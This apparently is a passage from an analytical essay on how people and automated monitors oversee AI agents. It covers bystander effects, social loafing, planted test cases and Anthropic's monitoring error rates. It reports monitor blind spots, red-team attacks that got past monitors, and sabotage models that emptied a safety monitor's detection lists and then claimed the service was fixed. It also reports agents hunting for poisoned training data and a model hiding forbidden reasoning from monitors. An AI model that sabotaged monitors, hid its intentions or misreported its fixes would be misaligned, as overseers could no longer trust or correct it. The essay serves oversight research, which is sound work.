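### Is it rational to skip the check?

A person who stops checking a reliable agent may be using their time well. A check is worth making if *b* × *c* × *H* is greater than its cost, where *b* is the chance that the action is harmful, *c* is the chance that the check catches a harmful action, and *H* is the loss that catching it would prevent. The table is based on the assumptions that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a check catches half of the harmful actions, and each check takes about a minute and costs $1.

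| Loss if a harmful action goes through | Expected saving per check | Worth $1? |
|---|---|---|
| $500 of repeated work | 2.5 cents | No |
| $20,000 | $1 | Breaks even |
| $1 million of lost data | $50 | Yes |

For ordinary work the objection is right, because it would be foolish to spend $40 on checks for every dollar they save. A company that demands that much checking will get careless checks anyway.

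But the comparison is misleading when rare failures cause most of the loss. If 1 harmful action in 100 costs $1 million and the rest cost $500, a check saves 52 cents on average, so it still looks like a waste. But if all the million-dollar failures occur among the 5% of actions that touch live customer data, checking only those actions saves at least $10 per check. A developer who stops all checking because the average check isn't worth its cost loses these savings too.

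The person who does the check is also often not the person who bears the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. The worker makes no errors of judgement but considers only personal gains and losses, which differ from the employer's. Some workers therefore check less than is best for the employer, even when the AI improves their chance of success. A very small difference in a worker's ability to find errors can also change the worker's best choice from careful checking to none. In the million-dollar example, a developer who expects to bear only $10,000 of the loss would spend $1 to save 50 cents, so will sensibly skip a check that is worth $50 to the company.

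Concealed harm makes the calculation unreliable, because nobody knows *b*. A developer who has seen 1,000 actions without a problem can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 cause a *visible* problem. If only a tenth of harmful actions are ever discovered, the same record is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 100. At that rate, even the check that prevents a $500 loss would save $7.50 on average. An agent with a concealed aim might also behave well until people stop looking, so its good record would be weak evidence of what it will do unchecked.

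People also don't seem to skip checks in the calculating way that the objection assumes. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets improved detection, but that rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. Someone who deliberately skips a check should know that the work is unchecked, but the programmers who missed silent defects were mostly confident that their code was right.

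### Fake weapons in real luggage

If people miss harmful things partly because they are rare, an organisation can make them less rare by planting harmless test cases. Airports already do this with threat image projection, which many countries require. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the system reveals that the picture was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that airports also use the results to assess screeners' performance. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

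Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted images. Real threats may be harder to find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners at work. The two figures come from different settings and aren't directly comparable, but a good score on planted images doesn't guarantee a good catch rate for real threats. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the planted images, they judged 34% to be visibly flawed or unrealistic, such as one showing a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners may therefore learn to recognise the fake images instead of the weapons.

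It is also uncertain how much planted cases improve the detection of real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, with students who searched for letters. In one experiment, adding test displays raised the share of real rare targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. The tests seem to have helped by making targets feel more common, which guided students' eyes towards things that resembled the tests. In another experiment, the tests did not improve detection of a type of target that never appeared in them.

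Chen and Howe had less success in a simulation of breast screening. They added images with targets, raising the share of such images from 4% to 44%, and the volunteers knew that images had been added. The volunteers found more of the genuine targets but also seemed to raise more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that they were better at distinguishing images with targets from those without than under the usual system of two readers. The volunteers had to judge ambiguous shapes, whereas Becker's students looked for a plain letter. An agent's questionable actions are usually ambiguous, so a company that plants tests should also expect more false alarms, which it may accept if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

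### Planting tests among an agent's actions

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in agents' work to find out whether people catch them. For approval prompts, a company could change only the displayed text, as Anthropic did with its hired testers. The software should reveal the test as soon as the person answers, then show the genuine request. The planted command should never appear in the agent's own record, or the agent may carry on as if it had proposed the command. Faults planted in finished code need another safeguard, such as an automatic block on merging until someone removes them.

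The tests also have to be believable. A command to wipe a server in the middle of a spelling correction is as implausible as the gun on the purse. In a better test, the agent would do something that fits the task but goes slightly too far, such as using a colleague's credential after a login fails. Becker's results suggest that the company needs tests of every kind of misbehaviour it cares about, because practice at spotting deletions may not help people notice a borrowed credential.

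The frequency of the tests is the hardest part to copy. In the two experiments described above, Becker's students saw one test for every three genuine displays. At that rate, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would face about 33 tests and would probably switch the prompts off. One test a day is more bearable, and would make harmful requests seem to occur about once in every 100 prompts. But when targets were that rare in the 2005 experiment, volunteers still missed 30% of them. Nobody has yet shown that so few tests would make developers more alert.

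They would be enough to measure alertness, though. Twenty developers with one test a day would produce 100 results in a working week. If the developers caught half, the company would know that they catch roughly 40% to 60% of tests of that kind. It could also see whether the rate fell late in the day or after a long run of harmless requests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records amount to workplace surveillance and that managers could use them to judge performance. Developers who fear for their jobs may refuse anything unfamiliar to pass the tests, so the company should also count refusals of harmless requests.

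## Why do people check less when someone else might be checking?

A reviewer who distrusts an agent may still check it carelessly if other people could catch the same problem. People feel less responsible for acting when others could act too, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Suppose the agent that borrowed a colleague's credential announces its pull request in a channel that ten engineers read. All ten may find the request odd but assume that someone else has already asked about it.

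### One witness or five

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, staged a medical emergency to test this idea. Students sat alone in separate rooms and discussed college life over an intercom that carried one voice at a time. One voice was a recording of a student who mentioned having seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and begging for help. Some participants believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four other students could hear it too. They couldn't find out what those other students were doing.

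| People who could hear the seizure | Participants tested | Reported it before the voice went silent, after about two minutes | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every participant who thought they were the only witness eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought there were five witnesses. The ones who stayed in their rooms were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Participants said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this hadn't affected what they did. If a company asks its reviewers whether having a second reviewer makes them less careful, they may also sincerely say no and be wrong.

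Darley and Latané suggested that witnesses share the responsibility and any blame, and can tell themselves that someone out of sight is already helping. That last thought is often reasonable, and it should be especially common among people who work online, because nobody can see who else has read a message.

The victim cares whether anyone helps. If witnesses decide independently, the figures in the table put the chance that at least one helps within two minutes at 85% with one witness, 86% with two and 84% with five. The larger group's size made up for each member being less likely to help, but the group was much slower. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone witnesses had helped, while none of the participants who believed there were five witnesses had. An AI agent can do a lot of damage during a delay like this.

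### Why someone usually steps into a street fight

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), a later review of the experiments, supports the finding that individuals are less likely to help when others are present. It also found that the effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies. In an earlier experiment led by Fischer, the presence of another person made much less difference when the danger was greater. According to The Psychologist, when a small, skinny man started to become violent, 50% of people sitting alone went to help the woman with him, compared with 6% of those sitting with another person. When the man was large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

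Evidence from real conflicts is even more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander intervened to calm the conflict or help a victim. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10%. PsyPost notes that the researchers counted even a calming touch as intervention, and that the cameras covered nightlife districts, where some bystanders had probably been drinking.

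The experiments measure how much the presence of others discourages one person from helping, while the footage shows whether anyone in the crowd helps. In the footage, an average of 16 bystanders watched each conflict and about 4 intervened, so most individuals did nothing even though most victims got help.

A street fight is also loud and plainly wrong, and bystanders can see whether anyone has stepped in. Colleagues of a misbehaving agent are more like the students on the intercom, because they often can't tell whether anything is wrong and can't see how the others are responding. A company can fix the second problem fairly easily by letting everyone in the channel see whether someone has taken up a question about the agent.

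### The volunteer's dilemma

Waiting for someone else can also be a calculated choice. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Each of *n* people gains a benefit *b* if at least one of them acts, but anyone who acts loses a smaller amount *c*.

Suppose each person stays out with probability *q*. Someone who acts is sure of *b* − *c*. Someone who waits gets *b* unless all *n* − 1 others also wait, which is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)) on average. In equilibrium the two choices must be worth the same, because otherwise everyone would prefer one of them. So *q*^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*, and the chance that nobody acts is

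*q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, so that *c*/*b* = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| People who could act | Chance that any one person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 50 | 3% | 19% |

The model predicts that adding people makes it more likely that nobody acts, but Philpot and colleagues found the opposite in the street. Bystanders at a fight probably don't calculate this way, and confronting an angry man also becomes safer as the crowd grows. Reporting an agent fits the model better, since a report takes the same few minutes however many colleagues saw the problem, and a second report adds little. Nobody has tested whether staff who watch AI agents behave as the model predicts.

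If people do behave as the volunteer's dilemma predicts, making reporting easier helps. In a group of ten, reducing the burden of reporting from a fifth of the benefit to a twentieth lowers the chance that nobody reports from 17% to under 4%. The dilemma also has another kind of equilibrium, in which one particular person always reports and the others never do. That person has good reason to report because nobody else will, and the others have no reason to duplicate the work. The group only has to settle who that person is, which a company can do by naming an owner for each agent.

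### Sharing a check with someone else

People may also accept a task but put less effort into it because others share it, which psychologists call social loafing. In early experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope in a group than alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) cites a 1993 meta-analysis by Karau and Williams on when loafing gets worse. People loaf more when nobody can judge their individual contribution, when the task seems to matter little, when a co-worker performs well, and when their work duplicates someone else's. The last condition applies when a second person reviews an agent's work, because that review is designed to duplicate the first.

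Loafing may be why pairs caught no more autopilot failures than individuals in the two aviation experiments mentioned earlier. Skitka and colleagues, who ran one of them in 2000, did not measure how hard people were checking. Cymek measured this in 2018, in a simulated chemical plant where participants could verify an automated system's decisions. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people verified fewer decisions in pairs than alone. Like the shirking guards Sagan warned about, they cut back so much that the two together did not verify significantly more than one person working alone.

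In that experiment, two people watched the same system at the same time. A reviewer who checks an agent's work usually comes after someone else, and the evidence on sequential checks is more favourable. In 2024, Cymek had volunteers search blurred images, made to resemble breast scans, for a rare letter E. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. In one experiment, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. In the other, the second inspector saw scripted marks presented as a colleague's. These marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, then missed every target in the last quarter.

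| Share of targets found | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Both inspectors combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second inspector saw no marks | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Second inspector saw marks (last quarter only) | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |

The differences between individuals could all be due to chance, but the pairs clearly found more than people working alone, and did at least as well as two independent inspectors would be expected to. Second inspectors who saw the marks spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds versus 8.9), though not significantly less than people working alone. Pairs also raised more false alarms.

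Sharing a check doesn't always make people loaf. Cymek and Manzey found a large drop in effort in a 2022 study where second inspectors saw the results of a nearly faultless partner and had two other tasks to do at the same time. In a 1997 study of document checking, the second person spent less time and missed more errors when following a very reliable colleague, but not when following a less reliable one. A developer who reads an agent's report between meetings also has a reliable partner and a lot of other work to do.

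### Looking without seeing

The partner can also be a machine. Cymek and colleagues asked 42 students to inspect 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and faulty soldering. Half worked alone. The others believed a robot arm in the same room had inspected each board first and marked the defects it found. The marks were scripted and left out 5 defects near the end of the session.

Students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of those 5 defects, while students working alone found 4.2. The two groups uncovered just as much of each board, spent just as long on it, felt equally responsible for the task and were equally satisfied with their work. The researchers suspect that the students who followed the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw.

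The result rests on five defects and about 20 people in each group, and it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. It also doesn't distinguish loafing from automation complacency, because the robot was both a partner and a machine that had been right for most of the session. If the effect is real, it is a problem for any company that judges reviewers by how long they keep a file open or how much of it they scroll through, because the students who missed more defects looked just as diligent on both measures.

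### A tool, an employee or Alex

Some companies now present their AI agents as colleagues. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% reported that their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes a firm that named its agent Kevin, where people ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when something goes wrong.

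The researchers suspected that calling an AI agent an employee rather than a tool changes how carefully managers check its work. A manager who uses a tool, such as a spreadsheet, signs off on their own work, whereas a manager who supervises an employee signs off on somebody else's, and a mistake seems to belong to whoever made it. But a company can't discipline an AI agent or hold it legally liable, so if managers blame the agent, nobody may be held responsible.

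In January 2026, the researchers gave managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. The documents were identical for everyone in the same field, but the researchers randomly assigned each manager one of three stories about who had drafted them:

- an AI tool that the manager had used
- ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager and appeared on the organisation chart
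- Alex, a recently hired human employee who also reported to the manager

The analysis covers 813 managers who passed an attention check. Its main measure of review quality is the F1 score, which combines recall (the catch rate) with precision (the share of a manager's flags that were right):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Managers who believed they had used a tool caught 41% of the errors, and about 70% of their flags were right, for an average F1 of 0.48. Calling the author an AI employee made no significant difference to any main outcome across the whole sample. The average change in F1 was less than 0.005.

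Wiles and colleagues then split the managers by whether their organisations already listed AI agents on a chart. The table shows how labelling the AI an employee rather than a tool changed each group's results.

| Outcome | Tool label, AI on chart | Change with AI employee label, AI on chart | Change with AI employee label, no AI on chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | −0.07 (16% lower) | +0.02 |
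| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them | 50% | +22 points (44% higher) | −3 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points | +1 point |
| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points | +2 points |

The 16% is a fall in F1, which depends on false alarms as well as misses. The catch rate fell from 37% to about 30% in this group.

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that managers were "passing the buck" when they asked for another reviewer. The experiment partly supports a kinder reading. Nearly every manager wanted another reviewer when asking carried no penalty, so the researchers tied a reward to the request. Managers who asked gained tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more. In the affected group, the average manager had caught about a third, so asking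 was usually the right choice. These managers' requests also matched their performance better under the AI employee label than under the tool label. They checked less well but seem to have had a fair idea that someone else should look. Their requests still make more work for a colleague, who may assume that the manager has already found the obvious errors.

### How much weight the subgroup can bear

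If the share was the same as in the survey, about 190 of the 813 managers had AI on their organisation chart, or a little over 60 for each label. The estimates are imprecise because these groups are so small. The label's effect on F1 differed by 0.084 between the two groups of managers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.16. The evidence is stronger for requests for review and weaker for blame, where the differences between the groups are not significant at the 5% level.

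Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find a subgroup where chance has produced an effect. To rule out other explanations, Wiles and colleagues also divided the managers by daily use of AI, industry and company size, and found no similar pattern. But even if a label had no effect on anybody, researchers who tried four unrelated ways of dividing the sample would have about a 19% chance of at least one significant result for any given outcome.

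It would help to know whether the researchers chose this division in advance. The public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three labels and the main outcomes but doesn't mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan isn't public, but it may well specify the division. The researchers do give a theoretical reason for it, which is that "AI employee" means little to people whose employer has never treated AI as one.

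The human label didn't lower F1 or increase requests for review among managers with AI on their chart, so the effect doesn't seem to come from the word "employee" alone. Several outcomes also moved in the direction the theory predicts, but they aren't separate confirmations because they come from the same few managers.

Even if the subgroup result is real, it doesn't show that putting an agent on the chart makes managers careless, because the researchers randomised only the labels. Organisations with AI on their charts tended to be larger and keener on AI, and they may differ in other ways that nobody measured.

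Most managers in the experiment reviewed the documents about equally well whatever the label, but public accounts have often left out these qualifications. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises an article by several of the researchers, cites a study of more than 1,200 managers and reports that they identified 18% fewer errors, without mentioning the subgroup. Fortune also presents the result as applying to everyone.

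The finding is strong enough to justify avoiding the word "employee" as a precaution, but not to estimate the size of the harm. Little is lost by avoiding the word, because the label did not make managers significantly more willing to adopt AI or to learn how to work with it.

### One named owner for each agent

Wiles and colleagues recommend pairing every agent with a person who answers for its work. In Dunham's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (2026), Wiles says this person should take the blame for the agent's mistakes.

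The experiment did not test this remedy, but entering a manager's name beside an agent's is probably not enough. Managers in the AI employee group already knew that ALEX-3 reported to them and that they had to sign off on its documents, yet those with AI on their organisation chart still assigned much of the responsibility to the agent. Before reviewing the work, the owner has to understand that its mistakes will count as their own. They also need time to review it and access to the agent's logs.

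The bystander research gives better support for a named owner. The seizure experiment suggests the main gain would be speed. One person who felt solely responsible was about as likely to act within two minutes as a group of five, but acted much sooner. Speed may be the most important factor when an agent is deleting files.

Having an owner also gives everyone else a reason to stop checking. In the equilibrium where one person always acts, the others never do, so nobody may respond to a problem that arises while the owner is on holiday. The company should name a deputy and ask colleagues to report anything odd, without expecting them to investigate. Colleagues also need someone other than the owner to report to when the owner's careless instruction may have caused the problem.

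### Making each reviewer's work visible

The research on loafing suggests that people work harder when someone can see what they individually contributed. In Cymek's 2024 experiment with visible marks, first inspectors knew that a partner would see their work. They spent 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the other experiment, pairs worked as hard as people on their own, even though they knew that the researchers would judge only their joint result, which ought to encourage loafing. Volunteers in a laboratory may try hard whatever the rules, so this is weak evidence about how reviewers behave in routine work.

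A company could record each reviewer's verdict on an agent's work separately and later tell reviewers which problems they missed. That would also narrow the gap that Huang and colleagues describe between how much a careless check harms the worker and how much it harms the employer. The records should include false alarms, because first inspectors whose marks were visible raised more than twice as many as people working alone, although that difference may be due to chance.

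### Hiding whether another check follows

A company could also hide from reviewers whether anyone will check after them, so that each has to treat their own check as the last. None of these experiments tested this, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Newer nurses in the 2026 hospital simulation caught fewer errors when they knew a colleague would also check, so they might have done better without knowing. But in a simulated inspection of copper components, people who expected a second inspection found about as many flaws as people working alone, and Cymek's first inspectors, who also knew that someone would follow, did no worse than those working alone.

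Hiding who else is reviewing could even backfire if people take more care because a colleague will see their work. It would also be hard to maintain in a small team, where people soon learn who reviews what. Hiding the first reviewer's *verdict* is easier and has somewhat better support, because the large drop in effort in the 2022 study appeared only when second inspectors could see a reliable partner's results. In code review, the software could withhold earlier comments and approvals until the next reviewer has submitted their own.

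## How should automated monitoring and human checks be combined?

People check less carefully as a session goes on, and also when they think someone else is checking. Session length does not seem to affect automated monitors. In the experiment with hired testers, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long a session had lasted. An automated monitor can also examine far more actions than a colleague could. But monitors make mistakes too, and someone has to decide what to do about the actions they flag.

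### Before the action or after it

A monitor that runs before an action can prevent harm, but it has to be fast because the agent is waiting. One that runs afterwards has time to process a whole session, but by then the action has taken effect.

Auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, checks some actions before they run and exempts many others. The agent can read and search files without a check, and it can edit files inside the project because version control can undo those edits. A second AI model checks shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and requests to start another agent. It compares each action with what the user asked for and with more than 20 default rules, which forbid actions such as switching off logs, deleting cloud storage in bulk or searching for usable credentials.

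The model first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. It considers the action again, this time reasoning in writing, only if it first decided to block.

Anthropic's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something harmful, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which may contain planted instructions. A version given everything did worse in Anthropic's tests. A version given only the actions missed the least misbehavior, but it blocked things users had plainly requested. Because of these restrictions, the monitor can't always determine whether the agent looked up or guessed the name of the job it is about to cancel.

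After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method instead of a way around the rule. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decisions go back to the user.

Anthropic also monitors its employees' agents after they act. In February 2026, according to its risk report, a monitor ran on at least 10% of code edits and shell commands for more than 90% of employees. Each time, it read the earlier actions in the session as well. The monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. Another model discarded common types of false alarm, and software summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

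### How often monitors are wrong

In March, Anthropic published auto mode's error rates on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Type of error | After the quick answer | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

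The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but causes more misses. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for ordinary work, but it represents only about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected those cases from actions that an employee had refused or that were flagged later. The set therefore excludes overreach that went unnoticed, which may be harder for the monitor to catch too.

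In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The person who gave the instruction is well placed to correct this type of error, because they know what they meant it to cover.

Auto mode has improved since March. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions and passed the successful ones to Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the monitor more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss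 rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure doesn't replace the 17%, because Apollo designed its attacks to be malicious, whereas overreach tends to look like ordinary problem-solving.

Another result from August is weak evidence that the monitor works, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves. None of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with planted instructions succeeded while auto mode was on, but only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off.

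The monitor that reads employees' sessions caught 91% of 187 artificial but subtle attacks in February, and a higher share in three smaller tests. Those rates apply only to the first stage, since Anthropic had not tested the filter that discards false alarms. In April, Anthropic added five transcripts from a practice attack to a day's traffic, and the later stages forwarded four of them while discarding 95% of all flags. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, and Anthropic said it regularly changed these filters without measuring how many real problems the changes caused them to miss. Commenting on the August risk report, thezvi notes that the later stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but also discarded most of the harmful cases in two of the tests.

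### What people added to the monitor

The experiment with 1,053 testers directly measures how much a human check adds to an automated one, because both judged the same commands. Anthropic reported how many commands each caught in total and how many each caught that the other missed, and subtraction gives the rest of the table. Anthropic did not publish the combined catch rate or the other percentages calculated below.

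| | Monitor blocked it | Monitor allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The monitor alone caught 89.0% of the commands, and the testers alone caught 13.6%. Combining their refusals gives a catch rate of 89.6%, only slightly above the monitor's, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the monitor missed (5.2%).

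The testers added little mainly because their overall catch rate was low. Dependence also contributed, since commands that fooled the monitor tended to fool people too. By the nuclear industry's method, the dependence was slightly worse than "high". But even if the misses had been completely independent, the testers would have caught only about 16 of the 116 commands the monitor missed, for a combined catch rate of 90.5%.

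A company therefore shouldn't expect much from running a monitor and also asking every developer to approve every command. People may still be able to help, though. The testers had to answer a stream of prompts about work they had no stake in, and the experiment doesn't show what they would have caught if they had seen only a few difficult cases, with time to read them.

### From a thousand flags to a few dozen

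When harm is rare, even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms, which makes it hard to decide which cases people should see. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor with an 89% catch rate and a 1% false alarm rate flags about 9 harmful actions and 1,000 harmless ones. If its false alarm rate were 0.4%, the published rate for auto mode, it would still flag about 400 harmless actions, and about 1 flag in 46 would be for a harmful one.

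Suppose a second filter discards 95% of the false alarms and keeps 80% of the real ones, roughly the rates found in Anthropic's small test in April.

| Stage | Harmful actions left | Harmless actions left | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 10 | 99,990 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 8.9 | 1,000 | 1 in 113 |
| Left after the second filter | 7.1 | 50 | 1 in 8 |

At three minutes per flag, a reviewer would need about 50 hours to read everything the monitor flagged, but less than 3 hours to read what the filter left. The filter removes nearly two harmful actions, but the rest make up a much larger share of the flags she reads, which should help her notice them. In the 2005 baggage experiment, volunteers missed 30% of targets that appeared 1% of the time and 16% of those that appeared 10% of the time. If the reviewer missed harmful actions at the same rates,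 she would find about 6 with or without the filter, and the filter would save her more than 47 hours.

That estimate is only a rough guide because its miss rates come from people looking for tools in pictures. It also assumes that the filter misses no more than a fifth of the real cases. If the filter missed most of them, as thezvi reports for two of the August tests, the reviewer would get a short list with few real cases in it.

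Anthropic's figures for February show how much can depend on this untested step. The researcher read roughly 1 transcript for every 500 flags. If 10 of the 10,000 flags had been serious and the researcher had picked 20 at random, the chance of reading at least one serious case would have been about 2%. Choosing from the summaries was presumably much better than choosing at random, but nobody had measured how much better.

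### Where a person reading the record helps most

An auditing experiment gives a better idea of what people can contribute. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it. An automated auditor then tested these models and two harmless ones in about 2,100 simulated conversations and tasks. In one task, a user asked a model to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns, so the monitor could no longer detect anything, and said the service was fixed.

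On its own, the automated auditor singled out only one of the three saboteurs. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, read some of the transcripts with the most worrying scores without knowing which models were which. He correctly identified all five models within two hours.

The software had already found the evidence but lost it when combining results from individual transcripts. Its scores and summaries for those transcripts were almost always right. Suppose 10 transcripts out of 2,100 score 9 for sabotage and the rest average 2. The overall average is 2.03, which makes the model look harmless, but someone who sorts the transcripts by score will see the 10 bad ones immediately. The software's written report lost the same evidence in a similar way.

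The conditions favoured Bowman, because three of the five models were saboteurs and sometimes stated their aim in writing. The conditions also put the software at a disadvantage, because the harmless models behaved worse than those Anthropic sells. The automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with a normal production model. Audits of this kind have since failed on harder cases. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the break-ins of 2026. In another exercise, which Anthropic reported in April, an audit missed a model that added faults to code only after several sessions with the same memory file. Monitoring the agents' work did detect that model, which is a good reason to keep both audits and monitoring.

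People who watch only automatic scores can miss evidence, as happened in Anthropic's own research. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, describes a group of Claude agents that shared a notebook while searching for training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. One agent had misgivings and decided to stop looking for new methods and only refine old ones. It recorded this decision in the notebook, and other agents adopted it. The scores stayed normal. After three days, someone who thought progress was slow opened the notebook and found the explanation stated plainly.

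The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening was a much larger test of dividing work between software and people, with more than 100,000 women. In one group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan, as is usual in Europe. Radiologists with AI support did about 44% fewer readings and found nearly 30% more cancers, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

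The trial supports the idea of focusing people's attention where software finds the most risk, but it differs from the supervision of agents. A radiologist still looked at every scan, whereas people can't check every action an agent takes. Radiologists also train for years to recognise one disease, and a biopsy soon shows whether their suspicion was right. Tumours don't change their appearance to evade the software, as a misbehaving agent might. The trial also combined risk scores with marks on the images, so it can't show how much each contributed.

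### What the monitor doesn't cover

A catch rate applies only to actions that the monitor examines. Commentaries on the August report by thezvi and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* give the sampling rates for the monitor that reads employees' sessions. It examined 25% of exchanges in which a common coding agent might do something consequential, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that involved tools. If an agent misbehaved in 10 exchanges and the monitor recognised misbehaviour in every exchange it examined, it would have a 94% chance of catching the agent at least once at the 25% rate, but only a 2% chance at the 0.2% rate.

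A second monitor read every response with extended reasoning from the most common agent programs, so coverage of those programs was better than the 25% suggests. Other work had less protection. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from its evaluations, and only afterwards. It has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents. For its own evaluations, it has added a check that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

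Monitors can also stop working without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a filter that was off for eleven months. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the filter would have flagged. When Anthropic searched the surviving conversations, it found no worrying misuse. This filter looked for dangerous requests from people, not for misbehaving agents, but any monitor can fail the same way. Staff who receive no alerts can't tell whether the monitor has found no problems or has stopped running.

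### Errors the monitor shares with the agent

A monitor can share the agent's misunderstandings, especially if it reads the agent's own account of events, as the monitor that missed the Mythos 5 case did. That account is useful evidence only while it is honest. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, errors in training repeatedly exposed Claude's private reasoning to the systems that scored its work, which can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. The exposure was greatest for Claude Mythos Preview, at up to 5.1% in the affected batches, and that model was also noticeably better than others at hiding forbidden behaviour from monitors that read its reasoning. It was also more capable in general, so the exposure may not be the cause.

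This is a good reason to use two monitors that read different things. Auto mode doesn't use the agent's reasoning, so a model that conceals its intentions can still fail the check if its action breaks a rule. A monitor that reads the reasoning may detect a bad intention behind actions that look harmless. But neither is secure against a determined opponent. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new ways past it, some of which Anthropic has since closed.

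### When the monitor makes people relax

Staff may trust the monitor too much or stop believing its alarms, and both have happened at Anthropic. The researchers in the notebook case relied on scores that looked normal. Elsewhere in the company, monitors flagged training tasks that a model could cheat on, and staff reviewed each flag. Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. By the spring of 2026, problems were also appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. During a month-long pause, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in its main training mix.

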